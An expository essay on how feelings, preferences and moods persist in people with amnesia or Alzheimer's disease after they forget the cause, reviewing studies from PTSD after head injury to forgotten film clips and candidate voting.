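Studies of groups found different rates of PTSD. Warden and colleagues (1997) examined 47 members of the American armed forces who had no memory of the event that injured them, and none had full PTSD. Six had the avoidance and alertness symptoms but did not re-experience the event. Bryant and colleagues (2000) studied 96 people six months after a severe brain injury and diagnosed PTSD in 26. Only 5 of the 26 had intrusive memories, but 25 reacted emotionally to reminders.

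Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as re-experiencing. If it has to include images of the event, people with complete amnesia should rarely have PTSD, almost by definition. If distress at reminders is enough, many more can qualify. Bryant's patients resemble the patient with hippocampal damage in that most of them had the emotional response without the memory.

Remembering still seems to make PTSD more likely. Gil and colleagues (2005) followed 120 people with mild brain injuries. Six months later, about 23% of those who remembered the event had PTSD, compared with 6% of those who did not. Forgetting may protect people by sparing them images of the event. But the injuries that caused amnesia may have differed in other ways from those that did not, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to forgetting.

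Even when someone with amnesia has symptoms, the symptoms may not come from non-declarative memory. Some people have islands of memory, which are brief recollections from an otherwise blank period. King (1997) described a pedestrian who had such islands and developed PTSD after a road accident. A patient may tell a doctor that he remembers nothing of an accident because he can't describe how it happened, yet still have a clear image of a headlight. In *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) propose that strong emotion briefly puts the hippocampus into a state in which it forms lasting but fragmentary memories. They were not writing about head injuries, but if they are right, we would expect any conscious memory of a frightening event to be fragmentary.

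Reconstruction is another possibility. People who forget an accident usually hear about it from relatives, the police or lawyers, and may see photographs of the wreck. In 1996 Bryant described two patients with head injuries who had vivid flashbacks of accidents they had not been able to remember, and he regarded the flashbacks as false memories. Harvey and Bryant (2001) later followed people with mild head injuries who could not remember all of their accidents at first. Two years later, 40% said they remembered everything. Some may really have recovered their memories, but others had probably built them from what they had since learned.

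A patient can also be afraid without any memory of the accident, true or false. A woman who knows that a car nearly killed her has good reason to be nervous in traffic, just as she might if it had nearly killed her sister. She may also remember the pain and the operations that followed. Head injuries themselves can cause irritability, poor sleep and difficulty concentrating, which doctors also count as symptoms of PTSD.

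A convincing case of fear outlasting memory would involve a reminder that nobody had told the patient about. Suppose a woman forgets a crash and her family tells her that a red van hit her car. If she becomes afraid of red vans, the family's description could be the reason. The crash itself is a much more likely cause if she fears a song that was playing on the car radio, which the driver of her car remembers but has never mentioned to her. A doctor would still need to play her other songs of the same kind and ask whether she had even a brief memory of hearing music in the car.

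## Liking and avoiding people who are not remembered

A song can become more pleasant to someone who has forgotten hearing it. Johnson, Kim and Risse tested this with Korsakoff patients in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985). They also tested whether the same patients could come to like one man and dislike another because of stories they no longer remembered.

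### Liking what is familiar

People tend to like things better after encountering them a few times, even if nothing good happened at the time. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. A common explanation is that people perceive a familiar tune or face slightly more easily than a new one, and mistake this ease for a merit of the tune or face. They don't need to remember the earlier encounters for this to happen. Remembering might weaken the effect, because someone who knows they have heard a tune five times may attribute its appeal to the repetition.

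Johnson and her colleagues compared the patients with two other groups of similar age and education: alcoholics without Korsakoff's syndrome, and people who were not alcoholics. They needed the alcoholic group because years of heavy drinking might change how people respond to music even if their memory is normal. Everyone listened to unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later, the researchers tested which melodies people preferred from a mixture of old and new ones, and how well they recognised the old ones.

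Hearing a melody beforehand increased the patients' liking for it as much as it did in the other groups, but the patients were significantly worse at recognising the melodies. If people had liked the old melodies because they recognised them, the patients' liking should have increased less. The patients may still have recognised some melodies, since scoring lower than the other groups does not mean they were only guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the liking did not depend much on recognition, but weaker evidence that it can appear without any recognition.

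Mere exposure could explain why a patient warms to a nurse who comes every day, but not why she prefers that nurse to another she sees just as often.

### The good man and the bad man

In the second experiment, Johnson and her colleagues showed the same people photographs of two men, with invented biographies that described one as a "good guy" and the other as a "bad guy". About 20 days later, the patients could recall almost nothing of either biography. But 78% of them preferred the good man, and they rated the bad man less favourably.

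Familiarity alone doesn't explain this, because the patients had seen both men's photographs. Unlike Claparède's patient, who had felt the pin, they had only learned some facts about strangers. Three weeks later they still held the opinions they had formed from those facts, though they could not recall the facts themselves.

Healthy people form such opinions easily. Bliss-Moreau, Barrett and Wright (2008), in *Individual Differences in Learning the Affective Value of Others Under Minimal Conditions*, showed people neutral faces, each paired with a sentence describing good, bad or neutral behaviour. People could learn whether a face was good or bad after seeing the pair only two to four times, and some were consistently better at this than others.

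The strength of the 78% result depends on the number of patients. The smallest group that could produce it is nine, with seven preferring the good man. That would not be strong evidence, because nine people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. In a group of 18, 14 would have to prefer him, and at least 14 would do so by guessing less than 2% of the time. The ratings also favoured the good man, which makes the result more convincing than the choices alone.

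The patients' poor recall does not prove that they had lost everything in the biographies. A recognition test could have provided better evidence, but only if its questions were about details that reflect neither well nor badly on either man, such as which of them grew up by the sea. If one biography had mentioned a theft, a patient who disliked its subject would probably guess that he was the thief, even while remembering nothing about him. Johnson and her colleagues claimed only that the patients lacked "voluntary access" to the information. Fragments of it may still have come to mind involuntarily, as the idea of a pin did for Claparède's patient.

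### Why the patients' opinions were milder

The patients' ratings were less extreme than those of the other groups. Suppose the other groups rated the good man 8 out of 10 and the bad man 2, while the patients rated them 6 and 4. All the groups would usually choose the good man, but the patients' preference for him would be much weaker.

The simplest explanation is that the other groups still remembered some of the biographies. A healthy woman who recalls that a man did something cruel can rate him low for that reason as well as for any dislike she feels when she sees his face, whereas a patient has only the dislike. If this explanation is right, most people's opinions of others combine remembered facts with feelings, and the patients' ratings roughly show the part that does not depend on recollection.

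Alternatively, the patients may have formed a weaker dislike in the first place. Johnson's theory of memory, MEM, distinguishes records of what a person perceived from records of what they thought about it, such as comparisons they made or conclusions they drew. According to the theory, amnesia mainly affects the second kind. Patients should therefore learn to like a melody normally, since this requires little more than hearing it. They should be less able to form an opinion of a man from his biography, which requires some thought about what sort of person would act that way.

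The weaker ratings could also reflect an effect of Korsakoff's syndrome on emotion rather than on memory. The review *Korsakoff's syndrome* lists apathy and emotional and social impairments among the symptoms. In *Judgment and memory performance for emotional stimuli*, Labudda, Todorovski and colleagues (2008) found that patients had difficulty judging the emotional character of material because they misclassified neutral items. Unlike most people, the patients also remembered emotional material no better than neutral material. According to Brion, D'Hondt and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Cognition*, researchers have studied these emotional problems much less than the cognitive ones.

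A general dulling of emotion doesn't fit the first experiment well, because the same patients came to like the melodies as much as anyone else did. But slightly preferring a tune may require less emotional capacity than forming a strong opinion of a person.

Testing people after several delays would help separate these explanations. If the other groups had stronger opinions only because they remembered the biographies, their ratings should become as mild as the patients' once they forget the biographies too. If the patients formed weaker opinions from the start, the ratings should still differ.

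Until someone does such a test, we can't safely assume that an opinion keeps its full strength after the reason for it is forgotten. A weak opinion can still decide a choice between two otherwise similar people, but it is less likely to decide the choice if the bad man has a kinder face or is the only person offering help.

### Boswell and the people who treated him well or badly

Boswell, the patient Tranel and Damasio studied, had a much larger brain injury than most people with amnesia. Encephalitis had destroyed the hippocampus, the amygdala and the neighbouring cortex on both sides of his brain. It had also damaged the front of the temporal lobes and parts of the frontal lobes near the midline. He knew who he was, but not where he was or what the date was. He spoke fluently, apart from trouble with names and some common nouns, and he was friendly and cooperative. But he could not learn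 any new facts, including which face belonged to which person.

He could still learn skills. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues taught him rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to follow a target on a turning disc with a pointer. He improved normally and was still as good as healthy people two years later, although he could not remember the instructions from one session to the next. All 28 of the other amnesic patients they tested also learned the task normally.

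Boswell also had favourites among the staff who looked after him, although he recognised none of them. He would go to some people and not to others. Researchers often measure liking in animals in a similar way, by giving an animal something good in one place and later seeing whether it chooses to spend time there.

Favourite people in everyday life are poor evidence that a preference has outlasted the memory of its cause. A kind nurse is usually kind every day, so Boswell could have judged within a minute of seeing her that she was worth asking for something. He might also have liked her voice or looks from the start. To rule out these explanations, the researchers had to decide how each person would treat him, then test him in their absence.

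*Subliminal social motivation* describes the experiment, calling the patient David. Over a week, he met three people who played different parts. One was warm, cheerful and generous, one was neutral, and one was cold and abrupt and made him sit through boring tests. Afterwards the researchers showed him photographs of all three, and he recognised none of them. When asked whom he would go to for help and who he thought was his friend, he picked the warm person 80% of the time and never picked the cold one.

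The encounters took place throughout the week, so Boswell may have seen some of the characters only a day or so before the test. That is shorter than Johnson's 20 days, but much too long for someone with Boswell's memory to have kept the encounters in mind.

How people treat him at the time can explain his everyday favourites, but not his responses to the photographs. A photograph of the cold character gave him no new evidence that she was cold, so he must have retained something from the earlier encounters.

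The percentages make the result seem more certain than it is, because repeated choices among the same faces are not independent. If he already ranked the three characters for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, there was a one in six chance that he would put the good one first and the bad one last. Repeating the experiment with him, with the roles swapped, would have been a much better check.

The researchers chose the cast to make a lucky match less likely. They gave the bad part to a young, attractive and normally pleasant neuropsychologist, a woman he would usually have liked. If he had chosen by looks, he should have picked her often. Familiarity should also have helped her, since he had spent a tedious time with her. To avoid her, he therefore had to dislike her enough to outweigh both her looks and her familiarity.

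### How Boswell could learn without an amygdala

Tranel and Damasio concluded that a person can learn this way without the hippocampus, the amygdala or the front part of the temporal lobes. Later evidence seems to contradict them. Todorov and Olson (2008), in *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*, found that hippocampal damage alone did not prevent people from learning to like or dislike faces, but damage that extended into the left amygdala and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe) mostly did.

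Todorov and Olson showed people a series of faces, each with a description of good or bad behaviour. Some faces looked trustworthy and others did not, and both kinds appeared with both good and bad behaviour, so the researchers could separate the effect of a person's looks from the effect of the descriptions. The participants then rated the faces for trustworthiness, likeability and competence, and chose between pairs of them.

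Healthy people, both young and older, gave better ratings to the faces that had been paired with good behaviour, and so did a patient with damage to the hippocampus. Two other patients, whose damage also included the left amygdala and temporal pole, showed little sign of learning. They still preferred the trustworthy-looking faces, as everyone else did, so they understood the questions and could respond to a face, but they had difficulty attaching a new value to it.

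Boswell had lost everything the two patients had lost, and more. If people need the left amygdala and temporal pole to learn to like or dislike someone, he should not have been able to do so.

The most plausible explanation is that Boswell learned from meeting people who were pleasant or unpleasant to him, whereas Todorov and Olson's patients had to connect a face with a sentence about a stranger's behaviour. The temporal pole seems to be important for knowledge about people and its emotional significance, and it has strong connections to the amygdala and to the part of the frontal lobes involved in decisions. A person may need the temporal pole to turn a sentence such as "he returned the wallet" into a liking for a face, but not to learn that being with someone is enjoyable. This also fits Johnson's results, because Korsakoff's syndrome usually leaves these regions much less damaged than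 they were in Boswell.

If the hypothesis is right, Boswell would have failed to learn from written descriptions of strangers, and Todorov and Olson's two patients would have learned to prefer a researcher who was kind to them.

Boswell also had more time to learn. He spent a week with only three people, while Todorov and Olson's patients saw more faces and only briefly. People with brain damage may need more time to learn what healthy people learn at once. His normal progress at rotor pursuit suggests one way this could happen. That skill depends on other parts of the brain, including the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that also help people repeat actions that have been rewarded. He might have acquired something like a habit of turning to one face and away from another.

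Todorov and Olson's two patients may also have failed for reasons other than their injuries. Bliss-Moreau and colleagues found that healthy people differ consistently in how well they learn about faces, so one or both patients may have been poor learners before they were ill. Todorov and Olson reported little learning rather than none, and a test of two people can easily miss a small effect.

A less likely possibility is that the patients had acquired a dislike that their ratings did not show. Damage to the amygdala can make people too trusting. Roger, a patient who had lost most of the same structures as Boswell, rated photographs of strangers as much more trustworthy and approachable than healthy people did. If someone gives every face a high score, good behaviour can do little to raise the scores. But Todorov and Olson's patients still distinguished between trustworthy-looking and untrustworthy-looking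 faces, and they had to choose between faces as well as rate them.

The amygdala's importance for conditioned fear is easier to reconcile with Boswell's preferences if those preferences came from a different kind of learning. *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients* explains that researchers distinguish fear conditioning from evaluative conditioning, in which something becomes more or less likeable because it appeared with something good or bad. The procedures are similar, but some researchers think people learn different things from them. In evaluative conditioning, a face may take on some of the unpleasantness of what appeared with it without becoming a signal that something bad is coming. Boswell may have disliked the cold woman's face without expecting her to do anything to him, and a fear test would not have detected that dislike.

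Boswell's case probably shows that people can come to like or avoid someone without an amygdala, as long as they meet that person and have enough time, but not that he learned these preferences in the usual way. A healthy person may learn them mostly through the amygdala, with slower forms of learning contributing too little to notice unless the amygdala is lost.

### How much one good or bad act changes an opinion

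An opinion of a person is most useful if it changes when they behave differently. To examine this, *Detestable or marvelous?* (Croft and colleagues, 2010) compared patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. People with ventromedial damage often have normal intelligence but make poor decisions in their own lives. Turnbull and colleagues mention that these patients repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business deals and don't seem to learn from the results.

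Participants first made moral judgements about strangers. They then learned about good, bad or neutral things each stranger had done, and judged the strangers again. The patients with frontal damage changed their judgements least, as the researchers had predicted. Those with hippocampal damage changed theirs most, even more than a comparison group with damage elsewhere in the brain.

The frontal patients' results fit the idea that people need an emotional reaction to an act before it affects their opinion of whoever did it. A patient who understands that a man cheated his friend but feels nothing about it may keep the same opinion of the man.

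It is less clear why the hippocampal patients changed their minds so much. Croft and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus supplies context. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* develops a similar idea, that the hippocampus lets people combine what they have just learned with information from many times and places. A healthy person who hears that a colleague lied can weigh this against other things she knows about him.

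Losing that information could make opinions more extreme. Suppose a woman's first impression of a stranger is worth 2 on a scale from −10 to 10, and she then hears that he did something worth −8. If she gives both equal weight, her opinion falls 5 points to their average, −3. If she has lost the first impression, her opinion falls 10 points to −8.

Forgetting the first judgement could also produce the result. Most people like to appear consistent, so someone who remembers rating a man 6 may hesitate to rate him 1 half an hour later. A patient who has forgotten the first rating would not have this reason to hesitate. If so, the hippocampal patients' judgements would be more honest than other people's, rather than lacking in context. The researchers could test this by asking each person for only one judgement and comparing people who heard about a bad act with people who heard about a neutral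 one.

There is some evidence that stronger emotional reactions play a part. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave patients with hippocampal damage classic moral dilemmas in which harming one person would produce a better overall result. The patients approved of the harm less often than other people did, and their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to approve of it more often than others do. But judging an imaginary situation doesn't require learning anything about a particular person, so these results support only part of Croft's explanation.

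The patients' moral values seem to survive. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin describing H.M. as altruistic, courteous and strict about right and wrong. When she asked him about William Scoville, the surgeon whose operation had left him with amnesia, H.M. said he was glad that what Scoville had learned from him had helped others.

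Johnson's amnesic patients had milder opinions than other people, while Croft's had more changeable ones. Both findings can be true because remembering more about someone can make an opinion of them more or less extreme. Johnson's biographies were one-sided, so anyone who remembered more of the bad man's life had more reasons to dislike him. But a single bad act counts for less when the other things a person remembers are neutral or favourable. The two groups are also not strictly comparable, because Korsakoff's syndrome damages different parts of the brain.

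If that is right, amnesia could leave a person with opinions that are weak after a long delay but unusually easy to change at the time. A carer who is abrupt once might lose a patient's goodwill faster than a healthy person's, and perhaps win it back faster too. Croft's experiment does not establish this, because the patients judged people they knew only from descriptions.

### Learning to like people in dementia

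Dementia is far more common than injuries like Boswell's, but there is less evidence about whether people with dementia can acquire new likes and dislikes. Most research on emotion in dementia has looked at other questions, such as whether patients remember emotional events better than other events or can recognise facial expressions. *Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients* notes that few studies have tried to change how patients respond to something without relying on their conscious memory.

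Blessing and colleagues made one such attempt in 2006. The review *Preserved and Impaired Emotional Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* includes it among several studies of emotional learning that used indirect memory tests. These studies address whether patients can learn an emotional response at all. They do not show that emotion helps such learning, because none has strictly compared memory for emotional and neutral material, according to the review.

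Fear conditioning seems to work poorly in dementia. Hamann, Monarch and Goldstein showed ten patients with Alzheimer's disease and 14 healthy people a green rectangle that sometimes came with a loud noise, and measured their skin conductance. In this study and another, dementia impaired the learning. This is not surprising in Alzheimer's disease, which often damages the amygdala as well as the hippocampus.

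*Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients* proposes that patients may still learn to like and dislike people even if they acquire little fear, for the same reason that evaluative and fear conditioning may differ in healthy people. Boswell's preferences make this more plausible, since he had no amygdala.

But his injury was stable, and much of the rest of his brain was healthy. Dementia spreads, and may eventually damage whichever parts of the brain he relied on to learn about the three characters. Even if most people with early dementia can learn to prefer a kind carer, some will probably lose the ability later, and a single test cannot show when.

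Studies of dementia also need to separate new preferences from old ones. A patient may like a new nurse because she resembles his sister, whom he has known for seventy years. The test that Boswell needed would work here too, with two carers who are each pleasant to some patients and unpleasant to others. For ethical reasons, the unpleasant treatment could be no worse than dull.

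## Sadness and happiness after forgotten film clips

A person may stay sad for a while after forgetting what made her sad. This requires no learning, so it might occur even in people whose dementia stops them from forming new preferences. In 2010, Feinstein and colleagues tested whether moods persist in this way by inducing a mood in patients with amnesia, checking how much they had forgotten about its cause, and asking how they felt.

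### Five patients with hippocampal damage

The five patients had severe amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Each watched sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another, for about 20 minutes each time, according to the University of Iowa's announcement in Medical Xpress (2010). The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias* and scenes of dementia from *The Notebook*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from a television show (Scientific American, *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*). Five healthy people took part for comparison.

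The participants rated their feelings half an hour before the clips, within five minutes of the end, and twice more over the following half hour. The memory test came 5–10 minutes after the clips, so the researchers knew what each person had forgotten by the last two ratings. According to NEJM, observers also watched how the patients reacted during the clips. This helps distinguish patients whose sadness had faded from those the films had never moved.

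A healthy viewer recalled about 30 details from a set of clips. Four of the five patients recalled no more than five details from either set, and one of them recalled none. The fifth recalled 15 from one set and 9 from the other. On average, the healthy group remembered six to eight times as much as the patients, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*.

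The patients still reported the emotion 20–30 minutes after the clips ended. Their happiness lasted about as long as the healthy group's, and their sadness lasted longer. BioEdge quotes Feinstein as saying that healthy people's feelings faded over time, but that in two of the patients the sadness did not fade.

The finding that amnesic patients stay sad for unusually long therefore depends heavily on two people. A single patient would be enough to show that sadness can outlast the memory of its cause, as long as that patient clearly became sad and clearly forgot why. The patient who recalled 15 details provides little evidence of this, because someone who remembers half as much as a healthy viewer could still be thinking about the funeral.

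Other amnesic patients may react differently. *Amnesia and emotion* describes AC, a severely amnesic man who responded normally when researchers tried to induce various emotions, except that he reported clearly positive feelings when they tried to make him sad. Three weeks later, he could retrieve a substantial amount of information when given cues or a recognition test. So some patients may be unsuitable for an experiment on lasting sadness because they don't become sad, and others because they remember more than they can freely recall.

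### The same test in Alzheimer's disease

Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, repeated the experiment with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. The eight sad clips included the scene from *Sophie's Choice* in which a mother in a Nazi camp must choose which of her children to save. Among the happy clips were home videos of babies. Everyone rated their feelings once before each set of clips and three times afterwards, and took a memory test about five minutes after the films.

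The patients remembered far less about the films than the healthy group did, but they went on feeling sad or happy. Some were still sad more than 30 minutes after the sad films. Happiness faded sooner, as Guzmán-Vélez confirmed in an interview with Maine Public (2014).

Four patients could not recall any facts about the films, and one did not remember watching any, according to Medical Xpress (2014). These four are the best evidence in the study. All of them were still sad after the memory test, and three still were at 30 minutes.

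This sample is larger than the first and more typical of people with memory loss, but it provides weaker evidence about the hippocampus.

### Whether forgetting prolongs sadness

Guzmán-Vélez and her colleagues also found that people who remembered less about the sad films tended to be sadder at the last rating. The correlation across all 34 participants was about −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, so differences in memory accounted statistically for about 14% of the variation in final sadness (the square of the correlation). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to −0.63.

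*The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains*, by Neuroskeptic, quotes a long passage in which the researchers suggest that forgetting makes sadness last longer. In their account, someone who feels sad for no apparent reason starts looking for one. A healthy woman soon finds the reason and can tell herself that it was only a film, but a patient keeps looking without success, which draws more attention to the sadness and prolongs it.

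This may be true, but the correlation is poor evidence for it because it combines two groups that differ in much more than memory. Suppose three patients recall 0, 5 and 10 details and rate their final sadness as 30, 40 and 30 out of 100, while three healthy people recall 25, 30 and 35 details and rate theirs as 10, 20 and 10. The correlation between memory and sadness is zero within each group, but −0.86 across all six people, because the patients remember less and are also sadder. Anything that left the patients sadder would have this effect, even if it were unrelated to forgetting.

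If recall was unrelated to sadness within each group, and the groups barely overlapped in how much they recalled, the patients would only need to be about 0.8 to 1 standard deviations sadder than the comparison group to produce a correlation of −0.37.

Alzheimer's disease could cause such a difference by damaging parts of the brain that people use to calm themselves down. The memory test might also have upset the patients. Five minutes after the films, researchers asked them questions that many could not answer. If failing made them sad, the patients who remembered least would tend to be sadder later. The test might also explain why their happiness faded sooner, since getting upset would prolong a bad mood but shorten a good one. It can't explain everything, though, because patients who did badly on the test after the happy films still reported feeling happy.

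The amygdala may also affect how long an emotion lasts. Guzmán-Vélez, Warren and colleagues (2016) found in *Dissociable contributions of amygdala and hippocampus to emotion and memory* that the ability of people with Alzheimer's disease to sustain an emotion was related to the size of their amygdala. Two patients with equally poor memories might therefore stay sad for different lengths of time.

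A correlation among the 17 patients alone would avoid mixing the groups, but with so few people it would have to be about 0.48 or stronger to be statistically significant. An experiment would be more informative. Ten minutes after the sad films, researchers could tell half the patients, chosen at random, that they had just watched sad films, and chat with the other half about something neutral. If a failed search for the cause prolongs sadness, the patients who hear the explanation should recover sooner.

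### Other explanations for the lasting mood

Moods normally take time to fade. A healthy woman who leaves a cinema in tears is still sad when she starts thinking about where she parked her car. The patients may have stayed sad for the same reason, without any hidden memory of the films to sustain the feeling. This is probably the best explanation of the main result, and it makes that result less surprising.

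Another worry is that people may say they are sad because researchers keep asking them about it. This explanation works less well for the patients than for the comparison group, because a patient who has forgotten a series of tragic scenes cannot use them to guess what answer the researchers expect, as a healthy viewer easily can. The patients also answered the same questions differently after the happy films. But a researcher who knows which films a patient has seen could still influence the ratings, as Claparède could have influenced his patient.

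Partial recollection is harder to rule out. The patients who recalled nothing may have kept fragments of the films, or they may have forgotten the film and kept the thoughts it prompted. A funeral scene could remind a widow of her husband's funeral, which took place long before her illness and which she remembers well. If she is still thinking about him 20 minutes later, her sadness has outlasted her memory of the film, but she knows why she is sad.

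### Familiar music

This problem is more serious when the material is personally meaningful. Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues (2020), in *Hooked on a Feeling*, asked 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 19 healthy people to choose music that made them sad and music that made them happy. Nearly all the patients had very mild or mild dementia. The researchers used each person's five most moving choices of each kind to make a recording of about four and a half minutes, much shorter than the earlier film sessions.

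People rated their feelings before the music, straight after it, and again about 10–15 and 20–25 minutes later. Five minutes after the music ended, the researchers asked them to name, sing or hum anything they had heard in the last ten minutes. They then played 15 short clips and asked which ones the person had just heard. Five came from the recording, five from pieces on the person's own list that the researchers had not played, and five from similar music. Including the unplayed pieces was useful because a patient who said "yes" to every old favourite would get them wrong.

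The patients did much worse than the healthy group on both memory tests. On a 100-point scale, sadness was about 18 points above its starting level right after the sad music and still 13 points above it at the last rating. Happiness rose by about 24 points after the happy music and was still 14 points up at the last rating. The healthy people became much sadder than the patients at first, but by the second rating the groups were similar.

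Seven patients could not recall any of the sad music after five minutes, and three of them did not remember listening to music at all. Five of the seven reported a rise in sadness of 25–50% lasting up to 20 minutes. Six patients could not recall any of the happy music, and five of them reported a similar rise in happiness.

The researchers asked people why they felt as they did. Among the patients who could not recall the sad music, one said, "I think my dog died," another was worried about the future, and a third thought that something had happened but did not know what. Claparède's patient also left out the real cause when she gave her reason, but she was right to suspect a pin, while these patients' explanations had nothing to do with the music. Their answers fit the idea that people search for the source of a mood. They also suggest that the search can end with a wrong answer, which may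 itself keep a patient sad if, for example, she decides that her dog has died. Guzmán-Vélez and her colleagues instead describe a search that does not end.

Some answers, however, may have been genuine reasons. One patient attributed their mood to the music being from a happy time in their youth, and the researchers think such memories contributed to the emotions. Someone who chose a song because it reminds her of a dead friend may forget hearing it but keep thinking about the friend. The film clips are better evidence in this respect because most viewers had no personal connection with the characters.

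Everyone heard the sad music first, because the researchers did not want people to go home sad without knowing why. The happy music came after a five-minute break, when people were probably still somewhat sad, so part of the rise in happiness may have been recovery from the sadness. But recovery alone should have made people steadily happier over the next 20 minutes, and they were happiest straight after the music, which suggests the music itself had cheered them up.

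The music experiment also casts doubt on whether sadness generally lasts longer than happiness in people with memory loss, because sad and happy music, unlike sad and happy films, had effects of similar strength. Reschke-Hernández and colleagues note that most of the happy film clips were jokes and funny home videos, while the sad ones came largely from feature films with music meant to move the audience. The sad clips may simply have been more powerful.

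All these experiments on lasting moods come from one research group at the University of Iowa, and as of 2026 no independent group seems to have repeated them directly. The closest independent study, Stanciu's *Emotional memory for basic emotions in amnesia* (2015), used a different method. It used stories to produce anger, fear, sadness and happiness in 20 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people of similar age. The patients could re-experience these separate emotions about as intensely as the healthy group. This supports the view that severe amnesia leaves emotional responses largely intact, but re-experiencing an emotion is different from remaining in a mood.

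### Minutes and weeks

The film and music experiments show that a mood can last for tens of minutes after someone has forgotten its cause. Nobody followed the patients for a whole day, but the music study allows a guess at how long the sadness would last. If sadness falls from 18 points above normal to 13 in a little over 20 minutes and keeps fading at that rate, it halves about every 45 minutes. About a sixteenth would be left three hours after the music, and too little to measure by the next morning. This guess is very rough because the ratings are imprecise and moods need not fade at a steady rate.

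The preferences described in the previous section lasted much longer. Johnson's patients still preferred the good man after about 20 days, and Boswell avoided the cold woman's photograph after a week in which he had met all three characters. Such preferences require the brain to store something about a particular person.

A lasting mood does not require this kind of storage. A patient who is sad 20 minutes after a film may only be in a mood that has not worn off, as a heart can keep racing after a run. The film experiments therefore don't show that amnesic patients can learn anything from an emotional event. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, similarly distinguishes the ability to feel emotions from the ability to learn the emotional value of experiences. It describes the second as more important because relationships depend on it.

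A person's likes and dislikes are poor evidence of their mood. A man can dislike a nurse for months and still be cheerful whenever she is out of the room. Researchers who want to know whether a forgotten insult spoiled a patient's afternoon have to ask about her mood that afternoon, not infer it from her choice between two photographs a week later.

The same experience can affect both mood and preference. A sad song may lower a patient's mood for half an hour and also make her like the tune more. *Newly learned items form long-term memory in severe Alzheimer's disease* describes work by Quoniam and colleagues in which people with Alzheimer's disease liked melodies more the more often they had heard them, although they were very bad at recognising them.

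Sadness can last for weeks in people with Alzheimer's disease, but in the cases doctors have described in detail, the patients remembered the cause. *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* describes two people who still felt desolate and lonely 18 and 20 days after a close relative died. Both often forgot notable events from a few days earlier and remembered few facts about the funeral, but they knew about the death. Thinking of it could make them sad again, whereas a patient who has forgotten a film has no comparable memory to renew her sadness.

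The longest delay in the film experiments was about half an hour, so they don't show whether erasing a painful memory would eventually end the suffering it causes. BioEdge presents the 2010 results as a challenge to the popular idea that it would. The results do show that the suffering would not stop at once, but someone who wants to forget a painful divorce is hoping to feel better next year.

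## Choosing cards and candidates: what a running evaluation can keep

The brain may not need to store much to keep a preference for weeks. Someone keeping score in a long card game can forget every hand and still know from the current total who is winning. Likes and dislikes may work similarly.

### A value that replaces the memories behind it

Suppose a woman's opinion of a man is a single number, V, from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good. Each meeting with him has a value r on the same scale, and her opinion changes by this rule:

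V_new = V + a(r − V)

This is the model of fear learning described earlier, with the value of a person in place of the strength of a threat. Here r − V is the prediction error, and a is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Once she has updated V, she no longer needs r, so she can keep her opinion of the person even if she forgets the meeting.

If the learning rate is 0.3 and she starts with no opinion of the man (V = 0), one very bad meeting (r = −1) changes her opinion to −0.30. Each later neutral meeting (r = 0) removes 30% of the remaining dislike, so over five of them her opinion goes to about −0.21, −0.15, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.05.

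In this simple version, the dislike wears off only through further meetings. If she doesn't see the man for 20 days, V is still −0.30. Real dislikes probably also fade somewhat with time, but the rule explains how an opinion could last for weeks in someone who forgets everything within minutes.

The order of meetings matters too, because the latest one always counts most. A very good meeting followed by a very bad one leaves her evaluation at −0.09, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.09.

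Different histories can produce the same value. One very bad meeting would take her opinion of the man from 0 to −0.30. Two milder ones, with r = −0.60 and then r = −0.58, would take it from 0 to −0.18 and then to −0.30, so she can't tell from the value whether he was cruel once or unpleasant twice.

This makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose she learns that the man's twin brother was the one who was cruel to her. She can disregard that meeting if she remembers it, but if she has only V, she can't remove its effect without knowing how bad it was and how many meetings followed. She should add back 0.30 if there were none, but only 0.05 if there were five neutral ones.

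Healthy people often seem to form opinions this way even though they could remember more. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* cites a review by Hastie and Park, who called it on-line processing, in which people form an impression as information arrives and do not consciously remember the details that led to it. Hastie and Park found this far more common than forming opinions from memory. People also tend to be more certain of opinions formed on-line and more likely to act on them.

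### Voting for candidates whose positions they had forgotten

*Remembering and Voting* (Coronel, Duff and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people with amnesia could hold an opinion of a politician after forgetting his policies. Coronel describes the method in *Voting without Remembering* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014). The researchers asked four patients about their political views, then showed them photographs of invented candidates along with each candidate's positions on important issues. One candidate's positions were always closest to the patient's own. The patients then took a memory test, meant to distract them, before voting.

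According to *Remembering and voting*, the patients consistently voted for the candidates whose positions they favoured, although they could not remember any of those positions. A good mood can't explain this, since it should have made all the candidates more attractive.

Johnson's Korsakoff patients preferred a man whom almost anyone would call good. In the voting study, whether a candidate was good depended on the patient's own politics. To form an opinion, a patient had to compare each of a candidate's positions with beliefs she had held since before her illness, and the result had to last after she had forgotten the position. So r can be the outcome of a judgement that takes some thought, as well as a pleasure or a pain.

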